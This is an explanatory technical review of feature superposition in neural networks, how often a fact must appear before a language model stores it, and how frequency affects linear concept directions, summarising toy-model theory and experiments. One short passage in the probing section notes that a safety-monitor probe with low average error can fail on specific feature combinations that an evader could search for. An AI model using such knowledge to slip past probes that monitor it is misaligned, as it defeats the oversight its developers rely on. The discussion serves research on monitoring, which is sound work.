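$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum in the middle is the interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ such directions.

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important ones and ignored the other 15. As all the features became rarer, it represented more than five. The less important features began to overlap first, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions longest. A version without the ReLU represented only five features, no matter how rare they were.

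### Why rarity makes overlap cheap

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, in which two features share a one-dimensional hidden layer. Each feature is on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0), independently of the other.

The network could store the first feature and always output 0 for the second. It then makes an error of 1 whenever the second feature is on, for an average error of $p$. Or it could give the features opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$, and compute the outputs as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If only one feature is on, both outputs are correct, because the ReLU sets the negative value to 0. If both are on, they cancel and both outputs are 0. That happens with probability $p^2$ and produces two errors of 1, for an average error of $2p^2$.

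With $p = 0.01$, ignoring a feature costs 0.01 and overlapping costs 0.0002, which is 50 times less. Overlapping is better whenever $p$ is below a half. (This is slightly unfair to the alternative. A network that ignores the second feature does better to report its average value, $p$, than zero, and the break-even point is then a third.)

The same arithmetic works when the two frequencies differ. If the features have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, ignoring the second gives an expected error of $p_2$, and overlapping them gives $2p_1p_2$. Since $p_2$ cancels from the comparison, overlapping is better whenever $p_1$ is below a half, however rare the second feature is. But overlapping affects the rarer feature more. If the first feature is on in 20 percent of inputs and the second in 0.1 percent, the network misses the second in one of every five inputs where it is on, and the first in only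 one of every thousand.

Three features can share two dimensions in a similar way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, the readings for the other two are negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. If all three are equally active, however, their directions add up to zero. The hidden layer is in the same state as for an input with no active features, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

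Packing in more features also creates positive interference, which the ReLU doesn't remove. Five directions in a plane form a pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart, so each active feature produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. This happens every time a feature is active, even if no other feature is active at the same time. A negative bias can cancel the false readings, but it also weakens the true ones, so the network has to lengthen its vectors to compensate.

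### Dividing up the dimensions

Elhage and colleagues found three outcomes for a feature: the network leaves it out, gives it a direction that overlaps with others, or gives it a dimension of its own. The share of a dimension that a feature occupies is

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where the sum includes the feature itself. This is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon. For features that the network leaves out, it counts as 0. The shares can't add up to more than $m$, so capacity here means dimensions.

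In 2022 Scherlis and colleagues treated these shares as a limited capacity to be divided among features. In the best division, as with precision in an efficient code, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount whichever partly represented feature received it. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less than this. It gets a whole dimension if even the last small amount needed to fill that dimension reduces the loss by more.

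Features share dimensions when each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the one before. If each increase helps more, the best division gives each feature either a full dimension or none. Shi and colleagues explain that in the simplified model Scherlis and colleagues solved, which case applies depends on a feature's kurtosis, the average fourth power of its deviations from the mean divided by the square of its variance. Kurtosis is high for quantities that are usually near their average and occasionally far from it. Sharing can be optimal only if kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve. An on-off feature passes that threshold if it is on less than about 21 percent of the time, and one that is on 1 percent of the time has a kurtosis of 98. Most properties of a text are rare enough to pass the threshold easily.

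Rarity also reduces the benefit of representing a feature, so a network may not represent a rare feature at all. Elhage and colleagues tested this with five equally important features in two dimensions. When each feature was active 5 percent of the time, their vectors formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more frequent moved the other vectors away from it, and making it rarer moved them closer. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite vectors, and the rare feature had no vector.

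Reverse water-filling also leaves out weak components, but there a component's share shrinks smoothly to zero. In the pentagon the change was abrupt, because at some frequency a completely different arrangement became better. Importance stayed the same throughout, so frequency alone determined whether the network represented the feature. Networks this small are hard to train, so the researchers trained each one several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. The result therefore describes the best arrangement they found, which a single training run might miss.

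### When there is room for everything

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of network with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features instead of five. Each feature was active with probability $p = 0.005$, so on average $\bar{E} = 50$ were active in each input. The researchers varied the width of the hidden layer.

In narrow networks, some features had vectors of ordinary length and the rest had vectors close to zero. The features were statistically identical, so a feature can be missing without being rare or unimportant. Presumably the random starting point determines which ones are missing. The number of represented features always exceeded the number of dimensions, and it grew with width until every feature had a vector.

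The width at which this happens depends on the balance between two costs. Leaving out a feature costs

$$L_{\text{omit}} = (\bar{v}^2 + \sigma_v^2)\,p - \bar{v}^2 p^2 \approx \tfrac{4}{3}\,p$$

where $\bar{v}$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the mean and variance of the feature's value when it is active, here 1 and 1/3. The width of the network doesn't affect this cost.

Keeping the feature exposes it to interference. Two random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of about $1/m$, and about $\bar{E}$ features are active at once, so the variance of the interference is proportional to $\bar{E}/m$. A negative bias filters out most of the resulting false alarms, but it also distorts the true readings. The rarer the features are, the stronger the filter has to be, because each one is silent, and exposed to false alarms, for more of the time. With the best filter, the cost of keeping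 a feature is approximately

$$L_{\text{keep}} \approx \tfrac{2}{3}\,p\,\frac{\bar{E}}{m}\ln\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

The two costs are equal at $m = \frac{1}{2}\bar{E}\ln(n/\bar{E})$. But each extra feature also adds interference to all the others, which doubles the width that the network needs before it is worth including the last one:

$$m^* \approx \bar{E}\ln\frac{n}{\bar{E}} = 50 \times \ln 200 \approx 265$$

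This is reliable only up to a constant factor, because the derivation assumes that $\ln(n/\bar{E})$ is very large, and here it is only 5.3. The trained networks represented all 10,000 features at a width of 350, or about 29 features per dimension.

The formula is much more sensitive to how many features are active at once than to how many exist. Doubling the number of features to 20,000, with 50 still active, raises the critical width from 265 to 300. Doubling the number of active features to 100 instead raises it to 461.

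Guo and colleagues trained their networks for 30,000 steps, and continuing to 50,000 changed nothing. Widening the layer did add the missing features. They were therefore missing because the layer had too few dimensions, not because gradient descent takes longer to learn rare features.

### Why common features come first

In further experiments, Guo and colleagues made the frequencies unequal, with the $i$th most common feature occurring at a frequency proportional to $i^{-\epsilon}$. Frequent features were then more likely to have a vector. Their theory simplifies this by assuming that widening the network adds features one at a time, from the most common to the rarest.

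When a network can't represent every feature, omitting the rarest adds the least loss, because the loss from omitting a feature is proportional to its frequency. This can't fully explain why networks omit rare features, because keeping a rare feature also adds less loss. It seldom interferes with the others, and the network seldom has to read its value.

A rare feature needs a stronger filter against false alarms, and that filter removes more of the feature's true signal when it is active. Representing a rare feature therefore helps the network slightly less per occurrence than representing a common one. Applying the formula for $L_{\text{keep}}$ to single features is only a rough extension, but it suggests that the loss from filtering per occurrence grows with $\ln(1/p_i)$. This logarithm is 5.3 for a feature that appears in one input in 200 and 7.6 for one that appears in one in 2,000,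 so being ten times rarer is a real but fairly mild disadvantage.

Rare features are also at a disadvantage even when the network has room for them. In the trained networks, more frequent features occupied a larger share of the dimensions and received less interference. When frequencies were unequal, the networks needed more width to represent every feature, but their total loss was lower because they represented the common features so well. A falling average loss is therefore poor evidence that a network represents its rare features adequately.

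Features divide sharply into represented and missing ones only if their frequencies aren't too unequal. The division was clear for $\epsilon$ up to about 1, but at $\epsilon = 2$ the lengths of the vectors declined continuously, with no gap. Word frequencies in natural text have an exponent of roughly 1, which is at the edge of the range where the division was clear. If the same holds for features in a language model, many rare ones may have short vectors rather than none.

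### Overlap that helps

These features all occur independently, unlike real ones. A text that mentions Lennon, for example, is more likely than most to mention the Beatles. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such correlations by training Elhage and colleagues' network on real text. The features were the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words like "the" and "of". Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs.

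When the researchers gave the network the word "Beatles" alone, the network barely reproduced it. In real passages, the network recovered more than half of the variance in whether the word was present, and in 81 percent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", its output for the word was more accurate than when the word appeared alone. The band members' surnames and other related words have directions that overlap with that of "Beatles", so they raise the output for "Beatles" when the word is likely to be present. If these related words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU keep that output near zero.

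Interference here is partly useful information, but the arrangement makes the network depend on context. For the pressure unit "mbar", related words improved the network's reconstruction in every test passage that contained it, and the network couldn't reconstruct the word in unusual surroundings. A rare concept in a language model might likewise be easy to detect in its usual contexts and hard to detect elsewhere, though these experiments haven't shown this.

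To find out how many words depended on the nonlinear step, Prieto and colleagues tried to recover each word from a network with 800 dimensions using a purely linear decoder. For the 522 most frequent words, this decoder recovered at least half of the variance. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder. The remaining 5,405 words, more than half of the vocabulary, presumably didn't reach it with either.

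Some of the 522 words probably share space by exploiting correlations, but passing the linear decoder test doesn't show that all of them do. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered 98 percent of the variance in the names of the months, no two of which were at right angles. But the test only checks whether a linear decoder works, so a very frequent word with a dimension almost to itself would also pass, without relying on correlations with other words.

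Width affects which of these strategies a network uses. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations like those of the months. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network would. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12, it gave each feature its own dimension. In the Wikipedia networks, the months separated into independent directions at widths where the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped in an orderly pattern.

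Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, favours using correlations. Filtering out interference requires a vector of length about 1 for every represented feature, so the squared lengths sum to about the number of features. If a network relies entirely on correlations, the sum only needs to equal the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, that is 800 instead of about 10,000.

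Even words the network reconstructed badly, with less than 30 percent of their variance recovered, had vectors near those of related words. With only 200 dimensions, the vectors already formed separate groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. So if a rare concept appears in a sensible place on a map of a model's concepts, its position may reflect only what it has in common with its neighbours.

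### Stored, but not linearly readable

Researchers usually look for concepts with linear probes, so it matters whether these probes can read every feature a network represents. In the example with two features in one dimension, the best linear estimate of either feature explains exactly half of its variance, however rare the features are. An estimate that uses the ReLU explains 99 percent when $p = 0.01$. Shi and colleagues conclude that a network may represent a feature even when a linear probe for it scores poorly.

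The limit of one half applies to linear estimates of a feature's value, not to detecting whether the feature is present. Many probes apply a threshold to give a yes-or-no answer. In this example, the rule "$h$ is greater than a half" detects the first feature correctly unless both features are on.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish between linear representation, in which the activations are a sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility, in which a weighted sum of the activations also recovers each feature's value. They study the general problem of how many dimensions a layer needs if at most $k$ of its $n$ features are active at once and the method has to work for every possible combination of active features.

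If the decoder can be nonlinear, a width proportional to $k\ln(n/k)$ is enough. Among all the sets of feature values that could have produced the activations, the decoder picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. A linear decoder needs a width that grows almost as $k^2$. The case where each probe points along its feature's own direction shows part of the reason. In the worst case, the interference from all $k$ active features adds up in the same direction, so to keep the total error below $\varepsilon$, each pair of directions can overlap by at most about $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions in $m$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so $m$ must be at least on the order of $k^2/\varepsilon^2$. Garg and colleagues prove that choosing the directions and probes more cleverly can't improve on this by much.

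The widths needed for linear and nonlinear reading both grow only logarithmically with the number of features, $n$. For a fixed number of active features, $k$, the number of features that linear probes can read from a layer can therefore grow exponentially with its width. Linear reading becomes difficult when many features are active at once. If $k$ doubles, the width needed for linear reading roughly quadruples, while the width needed for nonlinear reading less than doubles.

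Garg and colleagues also show that adding a threshold or a ReLU to the probe hardly changes the result. They require success on every combination of features. Guo and colleagues measured the average error, so their networks could fail on some combinations as long as those were rare. This looser standard explains how their networks could represent every feature at a width of order $\bar{E}\ln(n/\bar{E})$ using only a linear map and a ReLU. With 10,000 features and 50 active, Garg and colleagues' construction for linear reading would need far more than 10,000 dimensions, which is enough to give every feature its own.

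A safety monitor sometimes has to meet the stricter standard, because a probe with a low average error may still fail on particular combinations of features. Someone who wants to evade the probe can search for those combinations.

The best probe for a feature can also point in a different direction from the one in which a layer stores that feature. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap. A probe for "cat" avoids interference from "happy" if it is at right angles to the "happy" direction, but it then no longer points along the "cat" direction. In extreme constructions, a working probe can be almost at right angles to the feature it detects, though this can't happen if all the feature and probe vectors have lengths close to 1.

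### What toy models leave out

The formula for the critical width is hard to apply to a language model because $n$ and $\bar{E}$ are unknown. If the formula holds exactly, a layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for a million features if fewer than about 540 are active at once. With 100 million features, the limit is about 320. Nobody knows whether real models are above or below such limits. Sparse autoencoders have found millions of candidate directions in large models, but researchers choose the dictionary size in advance, so this isn't a count of the model's features.

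Guo and colleagues cite some indirect evidence. Earlier work found that the loss of open language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to their width, as it does in toy networks that represent every feature. Another study trained narrow models to imitate a larger one. Below a certain width, their loss stopped improving at a floor, and that width followed the same formula as $m^*$. The two findings suggest different conclusions, but both could be right because they concern models of different widths. Shi and colleagues consider the mechanism linking loss to width unproven.

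Neurons can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. Suppose two features lie at right angles, each with its own neuron. If both directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. So to demonstrate superposition, researchers have to show that the directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover the features.

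Another difference is that the toy loss rewards the network for reconstructing every feature, whereas pretraining rewards a language model for representing a feature only as far as that helps it predict text. A language model can therefore drop a feature that a toy network would keep. It may also represent some properties along curves or in several dimensions rather than along a single direction, as the circular codes for digits and months illustrate.

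A language model has to compute with its features as well as store them. Computing can take far more dimensions, according to a theoretical result by Adler and Shavit that Shi and colleagues describe. A layer can store $n$ on-off features in a number of dimensions that grows only as $\ln n$, if few are active at once. But for certain families of logical tasks, a fixed-depth network needs a width of at least roughly $\sqrt{n}$ to compute $n$ new features. A model could therefore have ample room to store a rare feature in one layer but be too narrow to combine it with all the others in the next.

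## How often a fact must appear before a model stores it

The number of dimensions in a layer limits how many features a model can represent at once, whereas the model's parameters limit how many facts it can store. A model needs a stranger's birthday in its activations only when someone asks for it, but it has to keep the date in its parameters all the time. In this section, capacity means the amount of information the parameters can store, in bits. A model can run short of room in its parameters while it still has room in its activations, or the other way round.

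### Bits per parameter

To measure this capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, so a model had to memorise these facts rather than infer them. With 200 possible birth cities, for example, a city carries $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits. If a model gives the right city a probability of one half, it still lacks one bit, so it has stored about 6.6 bits. The facts about each person carried about 47.6 bits in total, not counting the name.

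When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, they stored up to about 1 bit per parameter. The shape of the network made little difference. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

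Later measurements gave different figures. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.8 with 32-bit ones. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels. These estimates differ nearly fivefold, so the figure of 2 bits per parameter applies to one kind of data and training, not to language models in general.

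How much of a set of facts a model stores also depends on the rest of its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their useful text with seven times as much junk text. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk reduced the useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of 20. That factor fell to 3 at 300 appearances and 1.3 at 1,000.

### Sudden jumps in recall

Language models struggle with rare facts. In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on a question correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mentioned the question's subject. They then retrained a model without the documents relevant to certain questions and concluded that the link was causal. Mallen and colleagues found that year that models' recall was reliable only for popular subjects.

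Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented facts so they could control how often each one appeared. They mixed made-up biographies, similar to Allen-Zhu and Li's, into web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the fact exactly.

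In one experiment, researchers trained a 410-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens that included 1.28 million biographies. When the biographies made up 10, 20 or 30 percent of the text, the model recalled almost none of the facts in them. At 40 percent, it recalled about 80 percent of the facts, although each biography appeared only a third more often than at 30 percent (about 100 times instead of 75).

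A 70-million-parameter model, trained with 320,000 biographies, improved less abruptly. It recalled less than 1 percent of the facts when biographies made up 25 percent or less of the training data. Recall rose to 7 percent when their share was 30 percent, to 40 percent when it was 40 percent, and to 58 percent when it was 45 percent. Recall also jumped when Gu and colleagues fixed the share and increased the size of the model. With a smaller share, the model had to be larger before recall jumped.

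Longer training did not fix this. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer at a 20 percent share, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but it still recalled almost nothing. The 410-million-parameter model also failed at a 20 percent share after 200 appearances of each biography, though 100 had been enough at a 40 percent share. Whether a model stores a fact therefore depends on both how many times the fact appears and how often it appears relative to everything else.

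The result held for the 70-million-parameter model across three random starting points and several batch sizes and learning rates. The evidence for the largest models is weaker. Gu and colleagues saw similar jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but trained them on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively. With so little training, slow learning could explain the failures just as well as limited capacity.

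### The knapsack argument

The small model probably had room for the biographies. At 47.6 bits per person, 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits, while 70 million parameters could store about 140 million at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate. (This is only a rough comparison, because the two sets of biographies differ slightly.)

Gu and colleagues explain the failure by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity achieves the lowest average loss by using each bit where it reduces the loss most. Each further bit used for web text helps less, because the model captures the most useful patterns first. For random facts that appear equally often, each bit reduces the loss by the same amount until the model has stored them all. The best strategy is therefore to use all capacity for web text until the next bit would reduce the loss more if used for the facts. Every extra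 bit should then go to the facts until the model has learned them all.

As a made-up example, suppose a model has three units of capacity. The biographies need two units, and each reduces the loss on biographies by 10. The first unit spent on web text reduces the loss there by 12, the second by 6 and the third by 4. The average loss weights each reduction by that source's share of the data:

| Share of biographies | Value of each unit spent on biographies | Value of the first, second and third units spent on web text | Best use of three units |
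| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2 | 9.6, 4.8, 3.2 | Three on web text |
| 30% | 3 | 8.4, 4.2, 2.8 | Two on web text, one on biographies |
| 40% | 4 | 7.2, 3.6, 2.4 | One on web text, two on biographies |

Doubling the share of biographies from 20 to 40 percent takes the model from storing none of them to storing all of them.

Enlarging the model has the same effect. If the biographies' share stays at 20 percent, and the fourth and fifth units spent on web text reduce the loss there by 3 and 2.4, the weighted reductions are 2.4 and 1.92. A model with four units still spends all of them on web text. A model with six units spends the fifth and sixth on biographies, where they reduce the weighted loss more, and so stores all the biographies. More training doesn't change any of these values, which would explain why 3,000 appearances didn't help.

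The argument also predicts how rare a fact a model of a given size can store. Let a fact come up with frequency $f$ in the whole training mix. Storing one bit of it reduces the average loss by $f$ bits. If the loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $A M^{-\alpha}$, and web text makes up nearly all the data, one more bit spent there reduces the loss by about $\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$. The model should store the fact only if $f$ is larger than this, so the threshold frequency is

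$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies, divided into 100 groups that appeared at very different frequencies. For each model size, they found the frequency below which recall dropped under 80 percent. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The predicted exponent, based on how loss on web text fell with model size, was 1.283. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can store facts about 14 times rarer, rather than the predicted 19 times.

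They also tested released models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on questions compiled by Mallen and colleagues, with monthly Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. The threshold again fell roughly as a power of model size, but the exponent varied between families.

### Learning and forgetting

The knapsack argument describes the best allocation, which training may not reach. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggests that the course of training matters too. When they put a special token at the start of every useful passage, as a web address might mark text from Wikipedia, the 20-fold loss from junk text shrank to twofold. The token didn't make the facts more frequent, so it didn't obviously change the value of storing them.

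In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between one appearance of a task in training and the next. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted examples of two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition, using arbitrary tokens in place of numbers. The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples in every batch to one example in every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller models did, and they could solve examples they hadn't seen in training.

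The researchers then kept the overall frequency fixed and changed only the spacing, for instance by inserting 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch. Wider gaps made the models worse at the task. If only overall frequency mattered, as in the knapsack argument, spacing should have made no difference.

Their explanation is that a small model learns something from each rare example but loses it before the next one arrives, because updates from common text overwrite it. They showed this most clearly in a simplified linear network. In the language models, they looked only at the neurons most involved in the comparison task, and compared the direction of updates from ordinary text with the direction that would improve performance on the task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the two directions were almost at right angles, so ordinary text barely disturbed what the model had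 learned about the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the overlap varied erratically from batch to batch.

This account can be reconciled with the knapsack argument. In the linear network, a rare feature survives only if its frequency times its strength exceeds the same product for the weakest common feature the network keeps. Otherwise the common feature eventually displaces it. Gradient descent could therefore arrive at an allocation that leaves out rare facts by repeatedly forgetting them. But capacity in the linear network means dimensions, and the inserted tasks, unlike random birthdays, have a structure that a model can learn. Huang and colleagues present the language-model results as supporting evidence and haven't tested very long training.

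### Making each fact more frequent

If the threshold applies to the frequency of each fact, raising that frequency should help the model store the fact even when the biographies' share of the data stays the same. Gu and colleagues tried two ways of raising the frequency.

The first was to throw some of the biographies away, so that the rest appeared more often. With all 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-parameter model had learned almost none. With a random quarter of them, it learned 23.5 percent of the original set, which is nearly everything that was left. Keeping 56 percent of the biographies raised this to 40 percent, but with 62.5 percent recall fell back to almost nothing. (General performance stayed within the 2 percent drop that the researchers allowed.)

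The second was to restate facts more briefly, so that each took up fewer tokens and could appear more often. Gu and colleagues used real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people and added short entries containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these entries amounted to 10 percent of the tokens in the original biographies, a partly trained model learned about four times as many facts. At 30 percent, it learned about 20 times as many.

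The gains from such small changes are expected near a threshold but hard to explain if recall rises smoothly with exposure. They also mean that a model can learn very different amounts from two datasets of the same size on the same subject.

### Why the thresholds don't carry over

The numbers from small models don't apply to large ones. The 30 percent figure is also hard to interpret without the number of biographies. At that share, each biography took up about one token in every million for the 70-million-parameter model, but about one in every 4 million for the 410-million-parameter model, because it was trained on four times as many biographies.

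Extrapolating from the power law doesn't give a reliable threshold for much larger models. Going from 410 million to 1 trillion parameters would lower the threshold about 8,000-fold with the measured exponent and about 22,000-fold with the predicted one. The facts, the surrounding text and probably the optimiser would also differ. The direction of the effect does carry over, so a larger model can store rarer facts. A large model may therefore learn something that a small model failed to learn from the same data, which matters to developers who test data filtering on small models.

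Large models' average recall rises gradually with size, not in one sudden jump, because real facts vary enormously in frequency and each has its own threshold. By contrast, Gu and colleagues' biographies had nearly equal frequencies, so the models learned most of them at about the same point.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found such a gradual rise when they asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the score, from 0 to 1, roughly followed

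$$\text{score} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of publications on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula explained 60 percent of the variation. Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. Half of the papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had more than 2,419 citations, while for the 405-billion-parameter version the midpoint was 806.

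In this formula, a model ten times larger makes up for a topic having about 1,600 times fewer publications, compared with a factor of 14 from Gu and colleagues. The two figures measure different things, because new papers on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones. A gradual curve is consistent with both the shortage of dimensions that Smith and colleagues use to motivate theirs, in which overlapping directions interfere, and the shortage of bits in Gu and colleagues' argument.

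### Obscure facts in the largest models

The largest model that Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. This gap shows that scale hasn't removed the effect of rarity. By their formula, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, though that is a long extrapolation from models with at most 405 billion.

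In April 2026, Li used questions about obscure facts to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. The revised paper, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), uses about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. In the most obscure tier, the best models answered only 22 to 28 percent of the questions correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

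The size estimates are uncertain. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found that the first version scored small models too generously and included many ambiguous or wrong questions. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. In reply, Li agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

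A different finding passed all their checks. Among open models of the same size, newer ones were no better at recalling obscure facts than older ones, although they had improved greatly on reasoning tests over the same period. Better training methods apparently haven't made it much cheaper to store arbitrary facts. Li also found that a model's total number of parameters predicts its recall better than the number it uses for each token, as one would expect if the limit is storage. (Sturb and LawrenceC think the difference is smaller than it looks, partly because the second number varies little among the models tested.)

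Whether a model stores a fact seems to depend on how often that specific fact appears in training, and even a famous subject can have facts that rarely appear. Texts that mention a famous bridge, for example, nearly always name it but seldom give the year it opened. In Li's test, models answered 73 percent of questions about the names of the most prominent places and institutions, but only 47 percent of questions about their founding or opening years. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30 and 26 percent.

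Recall tests can also miss knowledge that a model has. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73 percent on Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51 percent. But in one of the harder tiers, the newer model refused 85 percent of the questions, compared with 15 percent for the older one. Li thinks these refusals explain most of the drop, though the test can't confirm that the newer model still knows the answers. The same uncertainty arises when a model doesn't answer a question about a dangerous fact.

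## How frequency affects whether a concept gets a clear linear direction

A model can recall a fact without representing it in a form that researchers can easily find or change. Linear probes and steering work well only if a concept corresponds to a consistent direction in activation space. Steering adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs, for example to make its text less hostile. If rare concepts tend to lack a clear direction, they will be harder to monitor and control.

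### Why the direction has to be consistent

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a formula for the effect on a probe when a concept's direction varies between contexts. Suppose a network's inputs are squares and circles, some red and some blue. Among red shapes, the average activations for squares and circles differ by a vector $u_{\text{red}}$, and among blue shapes they differ by $u_{\text{blue}}$. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between these vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

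Now train a probe to tell squares from circles using only red shapes, recentre its threshold, and test it on blue ones. If its scores roughly follow a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, its error rate is about

$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If $\|u_{\text{blue}}\|$ is four times $\sigma$, the probe misclassifies about 2 percent of blue shapes when $\alpha = 1$, 16 percent when $\alpha = 0.5$, and half of them when $\alpha = 0$. The information about blue shapes may be there in every case. The probe fails because it looks along the wrong direction.

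Yang and colleagues derive how $\alpha$ develops during training, but they assume every class has the same number of examples, so their theory doesn't apply to rare concepts. The evidence on frequency comes from measurements on language models.

### One linear map for a whole relation

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations. A relation links subjects to objects, as "capital of" links France to Paris. A language model gets from subject to object through many layers of nonlinear computation, but for some relations a single linear map gives nearly the same results. This map is called a linear relational embedding:

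$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the activation vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and $o$ is the vector in the final layer from which the model predicts the object. Merullo and colleagues found $W$ by measuring, for eight example subjects, how each entry of $o$ responds to a small change in each entry of $s$, and averaging the results. The offset $b$ is also an average over the eight examples, and $\beta$ rescales $W$, which otherwise tends to be too weak. If a map fitted to eight countries also works for the others, the model represents the relation linearly.

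There are two ways to score a map. Faithfulness measures how often it predicts the same next token as the model. Causality tests whether an edit based on the map changes the model's answer as intended. For example, Merullo and colleagues use the map to calculate how the activations for Miles Davis would have to change for the model to answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet", then make that change and check whether the model answers "guitar". They relied mainly on causality because a model early in training may give the same answer for almost every subject, and a map can then be faithful just by repeating that answer.

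### Co-occurrence and the quality of the map

The developers of the OLMo models publish the training data and a way to reconstruct the order in which a model saw it. This let Merullo and colleagues count how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by any point in training. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for roughly 10,000 names and terms, and fitted maps for 24 relations at eight stages of training. For GPT-J, an older model, they had counts only for the whole dataset.

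The average number of co-occurrences in a relation correlated more strongly with the causality of its map (0.82) than the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Causality averaged more than 0.9 for relations with more than about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The smaller OLMo model needed more co-occurrences, which is consistent with the earlier results on storing facts, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

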